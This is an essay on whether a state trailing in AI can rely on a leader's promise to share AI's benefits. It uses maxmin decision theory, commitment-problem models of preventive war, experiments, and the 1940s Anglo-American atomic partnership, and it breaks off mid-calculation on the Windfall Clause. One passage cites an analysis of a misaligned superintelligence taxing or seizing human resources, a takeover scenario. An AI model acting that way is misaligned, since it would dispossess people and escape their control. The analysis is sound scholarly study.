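# Doubtful promises to share AI's benefits and the worst-case argument for preventive action

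## The promise to share AI's benefits and the rule of judging by the worst case

Several American companies openly aim to build AI systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual tasks, and some developers in other countries share the ambition. Some strategists think that whoever builds such systems first could gain a *decisive advantage*, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Whether AI can provide such a lead is an open question. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that the holder would first have to overcome the great technical difficulty of reducing the harm from a retaliatory attack below disastrous levels. They add that foreign governments may act merely because they fear that a rival will gain such a lead.

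Rivals can respond to that fear by racing or by making a deal. Under a *settlement*, they stop racing for dominance through AI, and each is promised a share of the benefits. A guaranteed share should appeal to a cautious party much more than a gamble on coming first. But the promise comes due only after one party has pulled ahead, when it may no longer need its partners, and nobody can say how likely it is to keep its word. A cautious party might therefore conclude that settling is the reckless option, and that it would do better to race, sabotage its rival's AI projects or even attack while it still can.

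### Leaders, followers and what they promise

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) contains a worked example of such a deal. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence). The example begins shortly before an *intelligence explosion*, when AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. The United States and China each think they have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage if they race. While neither knows who would win, they agree on a fixed division of future resources and install automated systems to monitor and enforce it.

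If the United States moves ahead, it is the *leader*, the party that others expect to hold the most capable AI, and China is the *follower*, the party that depends on the leader's promise. The roles could be reversed, but Patell and Guest see some chance of a clear American lead, because the United States starts with several advantages and a small lead might compound. A *breach* is the leader's failure to honour the promised share. In a breach, the leader may take the follower's resources (expropriation) or end its independence (subordination). Patell and Guest call the extreme case "trampling", the use of a decisive advantage to undermine another country's survival.

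Smaller states face the same problem with less bargaining power. A middle power can ally itself with a superpower and hope that its patron wins the race, a strategy that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls "Vassal's Wager". Even if the patron wins, keeps control of its AI and avoids a major war, the middle power has no recourse if the patron breaches its sovereignty. A milder arrangement already exists. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, the United Arab Emirates used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to obtain a place in the American data-centre system and access to advanced models. Chatham House regards the UAE as a valued partner and not a vassal. That seems fair for now, since the UAE still has things that the United States wants.

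The promised share can take several forms. The simplest is money, and *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists cash transfers, equity in AI companies and a global development fund. It also lists access to AI systems, through applications, programming interfaces or openly released models, and the inputs countries need to build their own, such as computing power, data and skilled people. Much of the paper concerns poorer countries, but it notes that leading states may also share benefits to win cooperation on safety rules. The deal between the United States and China is broader, because it divides up future resources in general. Some states care most about respect for their sovereignty. Forethought's newsletter suggests that middle powers should demand a superintelligence that refuses to crush them.

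These promises fail in different ways. A leader can switch off an interface in minutes, and Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones. Money already paid or computers already in the follower's country would be harder to take back. The follower's *floor* is what it still has if the leader breaks the promise, and it depends heavily on the form of the share.

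### What a certain promise is worth

Suppose for now that the leader will definitely keep its word. Forethought has each power start with 10 arbitrary units of resources. The winner of a race ends up with 10,000 and the loser with 1. Under an even settlement, each gets 5,000.

Counted in plain units, the two options are almost identical. An even chance of 10,000 or 1 averages out at 5,000.5 units, so a power that cared only about the average would very slightly prefer to race. The settlement becomes attractive because of an assumption about how much resources matter. Forethought assumes that both powers care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A logarithmic utility function, u(r) = ln r, captures this. *Expected utility* is then the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted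 by their probabilities:

- Settlement: ln 5,000 = 8.52
- Race: ½ × ln 10,000 + ½ × ln 1 = ½ × 9.21 + 0 = 4.61

The sure amount with a utility of 4.61 is 100 units. So a coin-flip chance of controlling practically everything is worth no more to either power than a guaranteed 100 units, and the settlement offers fifty times that. (Forethought does the sum with base-10 logarithms. The base changes the utilities but not the 100.)

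The odds needn't be even for this to work. A power with probability p of winning values the race at 10^(4p) units, which is also the smallest guaranteed share it would accept instead. Whatever remains of the 10,000 after both powers have received their minimum is the gain from making a deal:

| Stronger power's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker power would accept | Gain from a deal |
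|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides would accept an even split until one side's chance of winning passes about 92 percent. A weaker power with a one-in-ten chance of winning values the race at 2.5 units, less than the 10 it started with, so it has much to gain from a promise to share that the winner keeps.

Forethought also finds a reason to sign early. Suppose the odds start even and then news moves them to 90–10. The gain from a deal falls from 9,800 units to 6,016, whichever power the news favours. Forethought proves more generally that if both sides share one estimate of the odds and update it rationally, waiting never increases the expected gain. This is awkward because it means the two powers should sign before they know which of them will have to keep the promise, and before anyone has had much chance to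 test how it would be enforced.

The model assumes that racing costs nothing and carries no risk of war or of AI escaping human control. Adding a cost or either risk would strengthen the case for settling. But the model also guarantees the 5,000 units, and Forethought doesn't think they would be guaranteed in reality. A power that became confident of taking most resources would have a strong selfish reason to defect. Forethought is "fairly unsure" whether such a deal could hold, but more hopeful than not.

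### Risk and ambiguity

If the follower knew that the leader had exactly a 10 percent chance of breaking its promise, it could include that probability in the calculation without changing the method. Decision theorists call this *risk*, meaning that the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty in which the evidence supports a range of probabilities rather than a single one.

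The distinction matters because people deliberately treat the two differently. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described situations in which many reasonable people refuse to choose as if they had definite probabilities in mind. In one of his best-known illustrations, two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in urn B. A player names a colour and wins $100 if a ball drawn at random from a given urn is that colour.

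Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from urn A. No probability for urn B can explain both preferences. Someone who prefers urn A when betting on red must think that red has a less than 50 percent chance in urn B, and if they also prefer urn A when betting on black, they must think the same of black. But the two chances have to add up to 100 percent. Ellsberg thought that such choices were deliberate and orderly. In his account, people who make them act as if bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than in their best estimates, though they don't actually expect the worst.

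A follower that has a leader's promise is drawing from something like urn B. It can dismiss some probabilities of a breach as too low and others as too high. Suppose that it can't rule out anything between 5 and 40 percent. The top of that range, 40 percent, is its *highest credible breach probability*, or q_hi.

### The maxmin rule

Standard expected utility theory requires one probability for each outcome, so it can't use a range as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) presents it as the prevailing theory of rational choice, and counts imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to it. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, offered a replacement for such cases, which Gilboa and Schmeidler published as a journal article in 1989. Their *maxmin rule* gives each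 option f the value

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)]

Here u is the utility of the outcomes, C is the set of probability distributions that the decision-maker takes seriously, and E_p[u(f)] is the option's expected utility if the distribution p is the right one. To apply the rule, work out the option's expected utility under every distribution in the set and keep the lowest figure. Then choose the option whose lowest figure is highest. For example:

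- Option X yields a utility of 100 on success and 0 on failure, and the chance of success lies between 40 and 70 percent. V(X) = 0.4 × 100 = 40.
- Option Y yields a utility of 30 for sure. V(Y) = 30.

The rule picks X, even though X might yield nothing.

The rule also explains why people prefer to bet on urn A. Someone who thinks that urn B contains between 40 and 60 red balls will value a bet on red as if there were 40 red balls, and a bet on black as if there were 60 red balls and so only 40 black ones. Both bets then look worse than a bet on urn A. The least favourable distribution therefore depends on the option being judged. A follower that uses the rule will judge a settlement by the highest credible probability of a breach, and a race by the lowest credible probability of winning.

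Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses exactly as the worst-case rule prescribes, for some utility function and some set C. Most of the axioms are common to other theories of choice. The two distinctive ones concern mixtures, in which a lottery with known odds decides which of two options the person gets.

*Uncertainty aversion* means that someone who is indifferent between two options will like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Urn B shows why this is sensible. If a fair coin decides which colour to bet on, the chance of winning is exactly 50 percent whatever the urn contains, so the coin removes the ambiguity. *Certainty-independence* means that mixing two options, in the same proportion, with the same unambiguous prospect never reverses the preference between them. The standard theory requires this for mixtures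 with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler weakened this requirement because mixing with an ambiguous option can act as a hedge, as the coin does. These arguments don't settle whether a government should accept the axioms when choosing between a treaty and a war.

Maxmin takes into account how large the credible danger is, but it is easily confused with a cruder principle, the *worst-outcome rule*, which looks only at the worst thing that could happen under each option and ignores probabilities. In the example above, the cruder rule picks Y because X can yield 0, and it would still pick Y if X were 99.9 percent certain to succeed. In Forethought's race, the worst-outcome rule values racing at 1 unit, the loser's share, while maxmin with agreed even odds values it at 100. If a betrayed partner also ended up with 1 unit, the worst-outcome rule would rate racing and settling equally, however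 small the chance of betrayal. The two rules give an option the same value only when C includes a distribution on which its worst outcome is certain. An argument for attacking a rival that relied on the cruder rule would hardly be worth refuting, since almost any peaceful arrangement could conceivably end in ruin.

### The argument for preventive action

*Preventive action* means racing, sabotaging or attacking a rival now to avoid being weaker later, when the rival is not about to attack. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), fear that a rival could gain a decisive advantage has led to preventive war in the past. One reason to doubt that it would do so over AI is that policymakers without experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They might change their minds if they could see a rival's systems undergoing an intelligence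 explosion. Patell and Guest believe that adversaries of the United States could come to accept a risk of nuclear escalation to protect their sovereignty, but stress that analysts disagree widely about how likely a preventive conflict is.

The maxmin rule turns this fear into an argument. Seen from the follower's side, it has four premises:

1. **The odds of a breach are unknown.** The evidence supports a range of probabilities that the leader will break its promise, and no single figure within that range.
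2. **A breach would be disastrous.** The follower would lose its resources or its independence, probably for good, because a leader with a decisive advantage could keep whatever it took.
3. **Preventive action has a better worst case.** If the follower values each option under the probabilities least favourable to it, some form of racing, sabotage or attack has a higher expected utility than settling.
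4. **One should choose by the worst case.** When the odds are unknown, a reasonable party follows the maxmin rule.

Therefore the follower should turn down the settlement and act while it can.

The conclusion follows if preventive action has the better worst case and the worst case should decide. The unknown odds and disastrous consequences of a breach count against the settlement, but they don't establish by themselves that preventive action has the better worst case. That comparison also requires an estimate of how badly a race or a war could go.

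## Why a leader may break its promise once it no longer needs partners

The argument for preventive action assumes that a leader might break its promise. States often keep inconvenient promises, mostly because they expect to deal with the same partners again and would lose by cheating them. Once a leader has a decisive advantage, whether it still has this reason to keep its promise depends on what its partners can still offer or threaten.

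### When a promise enforces itself

No court can force a superpower to pay what it owes. The promise has to enforce itself, which means that whenever the leader could break it, keeping it must be worth more. Suppose that a follower, once cheated, never cooperates again. The leader then keeps its word as long as

G ≤ δL / (1 − δ)

Here G is the leader's one-time gain from breaking its promise, minus any damage from retaliation. L is what cooperation is worth to the leader each year, minus the value of the promised share. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the leader values a unit of benefit next year compared with one now. If δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is nine times L, so the leader would pass up a one-time gain worth up to nine years of net benefit from cooperation.

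In the table below, the follower trades with the leader, makes some of the leader's chips and supplies it with skilled workers. The figures are invented, and δ is 0.9 throughout.

| | Before the lead | Clear lead | Decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, per year | 50 | 40 | 15 |
| Chips, per year | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Skilled labour, per year | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Cost of the promised share, per year | −20 | −20 | −20 |
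| **Yearly value of cooperation (L)** | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| **Value of all future cooperation (9 × L)** | 900 | 450 | 45 |
| Assets the leader could seize | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Damage from retaliation | −300 | −200 | −50 |
| **Gain from a breach (G)** | 400 | 500 | 650 |
| Does the promise hold? | Yes | No | No |

AI could move a leader from the left column of the table towards the right by doing the work of foreign specialists, helping to make chips at home and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. The leader already breaks its promise in the middle column, even though cooperation is still worth 50 units a year and retaliation would still hurt. A more patient leader would keep its promise there, since future cooperation is worth 950 at δ = 0.95. In the last column, even a leader with a δ of 0.99 would break its promise, because future cooperation is worth only 495.

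The condition also assumes that a cheated follower survives to withhold its cooperation. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting every day for years doesn't make them safer, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. Repeated dealings therefore protect a trading partner much better than they protect a state that one attack could destroy.

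### How a shift in power can cause a war that both sides see coming

Fearon's main puzzle is why rational states fight. War is costly, so some agreement should always leave both sides better off than fighting. Part of his answer is the *commitment problem*, in which both sides would gain from a deal, but one will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now. States may also fight because they hide their strength or resolve from each other, but a commitment problem can cause war even when neither side hides anything.

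His model of preventive war has a rising state, here the leader, and a declining state, here the follower. Each year they divide one unit of benefits. The leader demands a share, and the follower either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes all the benefits from then on. In this example, δ is 0.9, so one unit a year is worth 10 units in total, and a war costs each side 1 unit. The leader has a 50 percent chance of winning a war this year and an 80 percent chance in every later year.

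1. A war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 units to each side. A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each, so both would prefer it.
2. From next year, a war would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 unit to the follower, the equivalent of 0.1 a year. The leader will therefore offer it 0.1 a year, whatever it promised before.
3. The most that the leader can do now is to hand over the whole of this year's unit. Together with 0.1 a year from then on, that gives the follower 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 units.
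4. Since 4 is more than 1.9, the follower attacks.

If p₁ and p₂ are the leader's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is the follower's cost of war, the follower attacks whenever δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². In the example, a rise to 55 percent would not cause a war, because this year's unit would be enough compensation, but a rise beyond about 57 percent would. This can happen even if the leader is not unusually greedy or deceitful and the follower does not expect an invasion. In Fearon's account, the follower attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" from a stronger rival.

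The threshold is so low partly because the leader in this model makes all the demands and so keeps everything that peace saves. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when war follows even if the leader is as generous as it can credibly be. The shift in power from one period to the next must exceed the *bargaining surplus*, which is what would remain of the total if each side received only as much as it could secure by force. A leader cannot credibly promise to accept less than it could soon take by fighting. If the rest is too little for the follower, no credible offer will satisfy it.

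For patient states, and a war that permanently destroys a fraction d of the benefits, Powell's condition becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the leader's chance of winning. Suppose the war destroys 20 percent of the benefits and the leader's chance again rises from 50 to 80 percent. If the follower fights now, it can expect half of the remaining 0.8 units, or 0.4 a year. Next year the leader could secure 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 by force, which leaves at most 0.36 for the follower, so the follower fights now. If the leader's chance rose only to 70 percent, the leader could credibly promise the follower 0.44, which is more than the 0.4 it expects from fighting, so they would reach a deal.

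The threshold in this example is a rise of 25 percentage points. It would be 11 points if war destroyed a tenth of the benefits, and 50 points if war destroyed a third. A leader that starts with an even chance of winning can't gain more than 50 points, so in this model no shift in power makes it rational to start an evenly matched war that would destroy more than a third of the benefits. The rise also has to be fast enough to happen between one round of bargaining and the next. Two states might respond to a slow shift by renegotiating every few points, but an intelligence explosion might not leave them time to do that.

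A settlement could even speed up the shift in power, since the follower must stop racing for dominance. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Winter War of 1939. Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. Powell shows that such concessions lead to war only if one of them causes a large jump in the other side's strength.

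It is harder to say how often commitment problems cause real wars. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not credibly promise to show restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. Yet Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks the fear made them more willing to risk war.

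A rising state that foresees this commitment problem has a reason to limit its own strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why it doesn't do so before the problem arises, as states sometimes do by creating demilitarised zones. With AI, this is difficult partly because few limits accepted today would still constrain a state that had become vastly stronger.

### The power shift problem

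Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*. Whatever the United States does now to show that it will behave well has to remain convincing once it holds a decisive advantage. Its record as one constrained power among several might be weak evidence of how it would act without constraints. Penalties can also shrink relative to the economy. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, a deposit worth 5 percent of today's annual output would be worth half a percent of the new output.

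In one model, a state on course for a decisive advantage is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The state makes a promise and would lose m by breaking it. The rival then either starts a preventive conflict, which hurts both sides, or waits. If the rival waits and the state breaks its promise by exploiting its advantage, the rival loses more than it would have lost in the conflict. An aggressive state gains V from exploiting its advantage but loses m, so it keeps its promise only if m is at least as large as V. If m is smaller, an aggressive state would make the same promise as a restrained one, wait until it was dominant and then break it.

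A damaged reputation is the most familiar penalty for breaking a promise, but Patell and Guest doubt that it would be large enough to deter a leader. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Other countries usually punish a state that breaks its word the next time they deal with it, but a dominant state might no longer care how they treat it. A breach would still have some downside, since ruling as a tyrant may be less attractive than leading as an admired and prosperous country. The leader's aims could also change as it becomes dominant, which makes a breach even harder to rule out.

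### Which breaches would be disasters

Patell and Guest distinguish a leader that tramples its rivals from one that merely outgrows them, and the difference matters a great deal to a follower. The units and logarithmic utilities of Forethought's example make it possible to compare several kinds of disappointment with the value of racing:

| Outcome for the follower | Units | Utility |
|---|---|---|
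| The leader pays the full share | 5,000 | 8.52 |
| The leader pays a tenth of the share | 500 | 6.21 |
| *A race with an even chance of winning* | *worth 100* | *4.61* |
| The leader pays nothing, but the follower keeps what it had | 10 | 2.30 |
| *A race with a one-in-ten chance of winning* | *worth 2.5* | *0.92* |
| The leader pays nothing and takes nine-tenths of what the follower had | 1 | 0 |

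A follower with an even chance of winning would have done better to race only if the leader withholds more than 98 percent of the promised share. A follower with a one-in-ten chance is better off settling even if it receives none of the share, provided that the leader leaves it alone. On these figures, being outgrown by the leader is not a disaster, and it is not a breach if the leader hands over the full share. The utility function counts only what the follower has, so a state that cares about its rank in the world would mind being outgrown more than these figures suggest.

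Expropriation becomes disastrous when the leader goes beyond withholding new wealth and takes what the follower already owns. Subordination is worse than the table can show, because a state that has lost its independence can't defend what it has left. Such a state may live comfortably for years, but only as long as the leader allows it. Being outgrown does little harm by itself, but it can make both expropriation and subordination easier later.

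### Would nuclear weapons still protect a follower?

Fearon supplied much of the theory behind the fear that a leader will break its promise, but he doubts that AI will give anyone the power to subordinate a nuclear-armed state. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by much stronger countries. On this view, even an enormous economic lead from AI would not let the leader conquer such a state.

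AI could change that only by making possible either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Nobody could test the whole operation in advance, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI system could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could also add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. He thinks perfect missile defence would be harder still, and that a determined country could get round it with smuggled bombs or underwater drones. He makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, though that would raise bigger concerns than nuclear deterrence.

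In the last column of the first table, the promise would hold if the leader could lose 655 units to retaliation instead of 50, and losing several cities to a nuclear strike would surely be worse than that. But the follower also has to be willing to retaliate. Fearon likens a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which states bid by accepting more risk of escalation. A government fighting for its survival can bid very high, but nobody would believe that a government would risk annihilation to collect an overdue share of AI profits. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a follower's independence much better than its share of the profits.

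Nuclear deterrence does much less for the many countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, and Fearon accepts that AI could help an attacker take territory from them. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, adds that even a nuclear power might attack first if it wrongly believed that a rival's AI was about to make a disarming strike possible.

### Would the leader gain from leaving others productive?

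A leader that could take everything might still prefer to tax its victims, because they would then keep working and it could collect every year, whereas they would have little reason to produce much if it seized everything. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, makes this argument about a misaligned superintelligence that cares nothing for people and only wants their resources. Applying it to a dominant state is an argument by analogy, but the incentives are similar.

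Let S be the strong party's gain from seizing everything at once, s the small amount it could take in each later year, and T the yearly yield of a tax. Taxing is at least as profitable as seizing when the discount factor δ satisfies δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, which is another form of the self-enforcement condition. With S = 100, s = 5 and T = 40, taxing is more profitable for any δ above 0.63. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be far more patient than this requires, since it has no natural lifespan. The worst outcome would then require that people can't impose sanctions, that they can't escape to a rival, and that the superintelligence is short-sighted.

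A leader with a decisive advantage has already escaped sanctions and outpaced its rivals, so a follower would have to rely on the leader's patience. That patience helps only if the follower's output is worth having. If AI could do most of the follower's work and the tax yielded 6 units instead of 40, δ would have to reach 0.99 for the leader to keep its promise. Thompson argues from comparative advantage that even a superintelligence that was better at everything might leave mundane tasks to people and use its own computing power for something more valuable. This is a reason to expect some gain from trade, but the gain could be smaller than the value of the land, energy and minerals that the follower controls. A follower that pays whatever tax the leader sets has also lost much of its independence already, and Thompson himself describes the taxing superintelligence as a "rational autocrat".

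A very rich leader has little use for what it could take, which may be more reassuring. Suppose the leader shares Forethought's utility function. Keeping the follower's 5,000 units as well as its own raises its utility from 8.52 to 9.21, a gain of only 0.69, while a follower left with 1 unit loses 8.52. Even a modest concern for its reputation or its own idea of decency might stop the leader from doing so much damage for so little. A leader that wanted supremacy for its own sake would place more value on taking the follower's share.

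### Commitment problems in the laboratory

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested a simplified version of the problem on students at Nanjing Audit University who played for money, 230 of them in the three main treatments. In each of 20 rounds, a computer paired the players at random and made one the rising player and the other the declining player. Each pair divided 10 tokens in a first stage and another 10 in a second. The rising player made an offer in each stage, and the declining player accepted it or fought. A fight cost each player 5 tokens and gave the winner all 20 tokens from both stages. The declining player's chance of winning was 80 percent in the first stage but only 30 percent in the second.

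Fighting at once was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The rising player could pay no more than 10 in the first stage, and it didn't have to follow the plan it announced for the second. In theory, every declining player should have fought immediately. Abbink and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. In one variation, the declining player started with a 70 percent chance of winning, which made fighting worth only 9 tokens. In another, the chance stayed at 80 percent, but the rising player had to carry out its plan.

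| Treatment | Predicted first-stage fights | Observed first-stage fights |
|---|---|---|
| Large power shift, promises not binding | 100% | 56.6% |
| Smaller power shift, promises not binding | 0% | 41.0% |
| Large power shift, binding promises | 0% | 44.3% |

The rising players behaved much as the theory predicts. When a pair reached the second stage of the original game, the rising player offered an average of 0.47 out of 10 tokens. The declining players seem to have expected this, since non-binding announcements had no measurable effect on whether they fought. Still, when the rising player offered all 10 tokens in the first stage, more than half of the declining players took them. A cautious person might well prefer 10 certain tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average.

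Binding promises helped less than they should have, partly because many were too small. In 42 percent of cases, the rising player committed to a total of less than 11 tokens, and the declining player then fought 59.8 percent of the time. When the total was at least 11, the declining player fought 31.8 percent of the time. Nearly a third of declining players therefore rejected a guaranteed offer at least as good as the average result of fighting, which is a reason not to expect too much from guarantees alone.

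In additional treatments, Abbink and colleagues found that free conversation and repeated play with the same partner made preventive wars rarer. When a fight cost 9 tokens instead of 5, such wars almost disappeared if the rising player offered as much as it could in the first stage. They also cite an earlier experiment by Tingley (2011), in which players fought more preventive wars when future rounds counted for more. Patience thus gives a leader more reason to keep its word, but it also gives a follower more reason to fear its own decline. However, the students in Nanjing could lose only a few tokens in a round, so these results are weak evidence of how a government would act if it feared subordination.

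### Atomic partners and the McMahon Act

In 1941, British scientists were ahead of the Americans in working out how to build an atomic bomb, and Britain responded coolly when Roosevelt proposed a joint effort. The American project soon overtook the British one. By the summer of 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, was warning Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". Early in 1943 the Americans cut back what they shared.

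In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt restored atomic cooperation between Britain and the United States and promised that neither country would use the bomb against others without its partner's consent. British scientists joined the Manhattan Project. In September 1944, at Hyde Park, the two men committed in a memorandum to continue full military and commercial collaboration after Japan's defeat unless both sides agreed to end it. In November 1945, Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a short statement in favour of cooperation. Less than nine months later, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, which barred the United States from sharing most of what Britain wanted to know.

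The sequence of events fits the theory well, since the United States made its promises while British scientists were useful and broke them after it had the bomb. The motives fit less well, because the wartime promises were secret agreements between leaders, and most members of Congress knew nothing about them when they passed the Act. After Roosevelt's death, American officials had trouble even finding their copy of the Hyde Park memorandum. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had also strengthened the demand for secrecy. Fearon's model does not cover a legislature that breaks a promise it does not know about, but a settlement over AI would have to withstand that risk too.

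The damage to Britain was also limited. It lost a promised share of knowledge but kept its independence and its wealth, and its scientists brought home much of what they had learned. From that position, Britain was able to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952. The American nuclear monopoly, which ended in 1949, never gave the United States a decisive advantage, and the country still needed its partners. In January 1948 it offered Britain some technical information in return for a larger share of the available uranium and an end to the British veto over the bomb's use. The two countries resumed close nuclear cooperation in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

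## Why nobody can put reliable odds on the promise being kept

In August 1943, nobody could have given Churchill reliable odds that the United States would keep its agreement to share atomic research with Britain. Anyone who tried would have had to foresee Roosevelt's death, a spy scandal in Canada and a Congress that had never heard of the agreement. A country that trails in AI would find it even harder to predict whether the leader will keep a promise to share the benefits, because the leader's conduct may depend on a kind of power that no state has ever held.

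### Willingness, ability and terms

A follower may doubt that the leader will want to keep its promise, or that anyone could stop the leader from breaking it. It may also be unsure what the leader has promised. These doubts are easy to confuse, and different evidence bears on each.

The leader will break its promise only if it is both able and willing to. Let u be the chance that it reaches a position in which nobody can stop it, and w the chance that it would then want to break its promise. The chance of a breach is q = u × w. Suppose the follower can narrow u only to between 25 and 80 percent and w only to between 20 and 50 percent, and that any combination is possible. Then q lies between 0.25 × 0.2 = 5 percent and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent. A follower that distrusts the leader but doubts it will become so powerful could arrive at the same q as one that trusts the leader but expects it to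 become that powerful, though the two would need quite different reassurance.

The formula suits expropriation and subordination better than failure to pay promised money. A leader with only a clear lead might still withhold money because doing so would carry little penalty.

Unclear terms also leave open which event the probability is about. If the promise is "a fair share of the benefits", a leader that delivers a tenth of what the follower expected may sincerely think it has kept its promise. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, complain that both "sharing" and "benefits" are still nebulous. They also find a mixed record in other fields. In global health, poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research and usually received little in return, despite several international agreements. A follower that counts every shortfall as a breach will give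 a higher range for the probability of a breach than one that counts only expropriation and subordination, even if the two agree about how the leader will behave.

### The leader's future power

No state has ever held a decisive advantage, which widens the range of plausible odds in both directions. The nearest case is the American nuclear monopoly, but the United States still needed partners then. Strong states have kept some promises and broken others, and the follower has to decide how much of that record still applies. Habits of restraint might survive a decisive advantage, but if states showed restraint only because they feared one another, the record is far too reassuring.

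Doubt about whether a decisive advantage is possible mostly moves the range for q down. A follower that was certain the advantage was possible would set u at 100 percent, and its q would run from 20 to 50 percent. Allowing for doubt lowers the range to between 5 and 40 percent and makes it slightly wider. Patell and Guest add that the advantage might be temporary, in which case the promise would have to hold only until the follower caught up or the strategic situation changed in some other way.

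Hidden capabilities raise the top of the range but do little to the bottom. To feel safe, a rival would have to believe that the AI systems it knows about could not or would not help to trample it, and that no powerful systems exist that it doesn't know about. Patell and Guest think that confirming the second point might require invasive measures, such as tracking large amounts of computing power to rule out secret data centres. Forethought similarly worries that the technologies that would let one side break away from a deal could be fairly easy to build up in secret. The absence of a visible lead is therefore weak reassurance. A clean inspection would also go out of date quickly, since an approved system could help to build an unapproved successor or invent weapons that work without AI.

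### The leader's future aims

Even a follower that trusts the present government has to consider whether the next one will keep the promise. In 2015 the United States and five other powers made a deal with Iran that limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. In May 2018 a new American president withdrew the United States from the deal, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

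A single change of government mainly widens the range for w, since the new government could be more trustworthy or less. A long series of changes also raises w, because one bad government is enough if a breach can't be undone. A modest disagreement about each government can also grow into a large one about the settlement. If each new government independently has between a 1 and a 10 percent chance of breaking the promise, the chance that at least one of ten will break it is between about 10 and 65 percent.

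Gaining power can also change a state's aims. Theories of signalling usually give each state a *type*, a set of characteristics that others can't observe. Here the type is how much the leading state would want to exploit a decisive advantage. Most models assume that a state's type never changes, so a signal that reveals it today also shows what the state will want later. But the type can change as new people take office and the people already there change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the *type shift problem*.

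One change to the model of restrained and aggressive states shows the effect. The leader's promise would be completely convincing if the leader's type were fixed, but with probability p, a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. The follower loses c if it fights and a larger amount, V_B, if it is trampled.

1. If the follower waits, it loses nothing with probability 1 − p and loses V_B with probability p. Its expected loss is pV_B.
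2. If it fights, it loses c.
3. It therefore holds back only if p ≤ c/V_B.

If the follower would lose 20 in a conflict and 100 by being trampled, it can tolerate up to a 20 percent chance that the leader's aims will change. A credible range of 5 to 40 percent includes values above and below that threshold, so the follower can't decide what to do from the range alone.

The type shift problem widens the range and moves it upwards. Officials have never faced this kind of temptation, and Patell and Guest expect that rivals may assume by default that power would make those officials more aggressive. They could be wrong, because a government that feels completely safe might become more generous. But a follower can't observe that in advance, and fear is the more natural response.

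### What existing promises oblige anyone to do

Several proposals and pledges to share the wealth from AI exist. Those described below promise nothing to a rival state, but they show how much a promise can leave unspecified.

The most carefully worked out is a proposal by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*. A firm that signs the clause agrees to give away part of its profits if they become enormous compared with gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. In an illustrative version, it owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between there and 1 percent of output, 20 percent of the next slice, up to 10 percent of output, and half of anything beyond that. Suppose that a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion:

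- It owes nothing on the first $268 billion.
- It owes 1 percent of the next $2,412 billion, or $24 billion.
- It owes 20 percent of the remaining $2,320 billion, or $464 billion.

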